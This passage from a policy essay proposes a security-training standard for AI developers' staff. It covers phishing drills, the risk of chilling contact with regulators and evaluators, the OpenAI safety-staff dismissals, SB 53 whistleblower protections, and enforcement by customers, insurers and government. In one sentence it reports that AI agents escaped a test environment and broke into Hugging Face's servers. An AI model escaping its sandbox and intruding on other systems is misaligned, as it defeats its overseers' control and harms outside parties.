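The total of $38,000 is about 0.3% of what the company spends on staff time, if its 60 employees each work 2,000 hours a year. A company that trains AI models can afford that, but a small clinic that uses one might reasonably adopt only the keys, the call-back rule and a phone number for reporting mistakes.

Publishing the requirements would also tell attackers what to expect. Most of this would discourage them, since a caller who knows that the help desk always calls back has less reason to phone. The company can withhold the details that would help them, such as who is in Tier 2, which numbers are on file and when the exercises take place. But attackers could also use a public standard as a pretext, much as callers have already used the switch to passkeys, by posing as auditors and asking staff to sign in to a "compliance portal". Auditors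 should never ask anyone to sign in or install anything, and staff should check an auditor's identity as they would anyone else's.

The objection that tests damage trust is harder to answer. Consent, careful lures and a promise not to punish people reduce the damage, but the draft still includes four surprise messages a year. If the anonymous survey shows that staff have become afraid to report mistakes, the company should switch to announced drills, which would still let it measure how quickly staff report.

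### Staff who stop talking to outsiders

Training against deception could make staff less willing to talk to journalists, government investigators and outside safety evaluators, which would be a more serious harm than resentment. Staff learn to be wary of a stranger who shows interest in their work, shares their worries about safety and wants to talk privately about an unreleased model. That description fits these outsiders as well as some spies. None of the phishing experiments measured whether training has this effect.

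Insider-threat training could make this worse by encouraging colleagues to inform on each other. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such training "to improve peer-to-peer accountability". An employee who has taken it might see Frances copying safety results for a regulator and report her for theft.

A case at OpenAI shows what can happen when people disagree about the rules for outside contacts. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang.

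OpenAI says an investigation found that the safety researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published the details.

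The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Wang says she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that Wang had access to the email for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. They also write that Balesni, who was working with other companies to ensure AI models can still be monitored, had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had kept his managers informed.

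The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company may dismiss someone for mishandling secrets and may have good reasons not to publish the details. But OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers write that OpenAI was still developing them during the investigation. A colleague who reads both accounts can't tell which conversations are safe and may decide to avoid them all. A clear statement from OpenAI of how employees may work with outside safety groups, as requested in the letter, would be useful whoever is right. If Wang's account is accurate and complete, clause 7 would have protected her, because she promptly reported her own mistake.

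In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet.

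Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A list of approved contacts helps employees spot someone posing as an evaluator, but it also forces an employee with an unwelcome concern to reveal it to the employer. A standard can keep the security benefit by using the list only to confirm who someone is. The company should state separately, in writing and beforehand, whether employees may speak to that person.

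Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a useful way to handle disputes about access. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, but Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Frances's company could similarly let employees go to a named board member if a manager tells them not to speak to an evaluator.

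### What the law protects, and what a standard can add

Some rules against talking to outsiders would be illegal in California. Under SB 53, as published on FindLaw, a company that trains the most advanced models can't use a policy or contract to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone senior at the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

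LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes large gaps in the law's protection. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic danger only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. A court may have to decide whether that includes anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection under SB 53. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue. California's general whistleblower law gives broader protection to employees who report a breach of the law, but both laws cover only reports to the authorities or inside the company, not to a journalist.

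Contracts can silence people more effectively than training can. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI relented after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). An auditor checking clause 8 should therefore read exit agreements as well as induction slides.

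The security course itself could include this wording:

> Security rules do not stop you from making a disclosure that the law protects. You do not need to tell the company or get its permission. Check who you are speaking to by calling their organisation on a number you found yourself. Nobody needs you to hand over your password or security key, or to install anything, in order to hear your concern.

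Suppose someone claiming to work for the attorney general phones Frances about a theft of model weights. She hangs up, finds the office's public number and calls it from her own phone. This lets her talk to a genuine caller without her employer knowing, while an impostor learns nothing. She can check a journalist the same way by calling the newsroom, though she may have no legal protection for what she then says. The company can promise not to punish her for sharing opinions or information that isn't confidential, and the course should tell her plainly what that promise doesn't cover.

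Three other parts of the programme need limits:

- The team's shared list of unusual approaches should not include contacts that an employee believes are lawful disclosures, or it will become a record of who talks to regulators.
- Simulated phishing should never pose as a regulator, journalist, evaluator or whistleblower hotline. Attackers may use these disguises, but staff can practise handling them in announced rehearsals.
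- Lessons on insider threats should explain that contacting a regulator is not suspicious in itself.

SB 53 lets a company notify employees of their rights once a year, if each employee acknowledges the notice. The company could include that notice in the security refresher so that staff get both messages together. It could also run a short anonymous survey before and after the refresher on whether staff know how to reach an evaluator or regulator, and whether they expect to get in trouble for doing so. If more people expect trouble afterwards, the course needs rewriting, even if reporting of phishing has improved.

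### Who could enforce it

The employer can act fastest. Frances's chief executive could adopt all nine clauses next week and would have access to every record needed to check them, but could also drop a clause when it delays a release. Publishing the standard would make it harder to drop one quietly.

A large customer can write the standard into its contract and refuse to renew if the company doesn't meet it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that customers' contracts already require some developers to meet SOC 2, a common security audit. However, a hospital cares most about its own patients' data and might never ask who can copy the model's weights. If ten customers each wrote their own standard, the company's security lead would have to fill in ten sets of forms, so customers should agree to accept one auditor's report.

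Insurers have an unusually good reason to care whether protections work, because they pay when protections fail. An insurer could charge a company less if none of its accounts accept login codes sent by text message, which the insurer can check from a settings report. A discount for rehearsing scam calls with staff would be harder to set, because nobody has good figures on how much rehearsals reduce losses. The insurer might also refuse to pay after an attack if the company had stopped meeting a condition of the policy, which would give staff a reason to hide what happened. The policy should therefore never penalise a company because an employee reported a mistake.

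An industry body could find out whether the exercises work, which no 60-person company can do alone. Suppose 30% of help-desk workers would reset a login for an impostor, and rehearsal lowers this to 10%. Detecting that difference would take about 59 rehearsed and 59 unrehearsed workers, according to the formula for sizing a phishing test. Thirty companies with four help-desk workers each could run the experiment together by giving half of each team its rehearsals first. But the body would have less power to make companies comply, because a member that disliked the result could leave.

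Government can reach companies that would never volunteer. In the United States, the quickest way to introduce a training standard is probably through the White House Accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Accord's six signatories have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They could include a help-desk test in those standards, but the Accord doesn't cover a company like Frances's.

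*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The regulator would mainly evaluate models, so Congress would have to ask separately for checks on how developers prepare their staff. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could try stricter rules first.

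A regulator could require the clauses on logins, resets, reporting speed, honest reports and outside contacts, and let employers decide the hours and content of teaching. It should also let employers delay a course for a randomly chosen group of staff, so that it's possible to test whether the course works.
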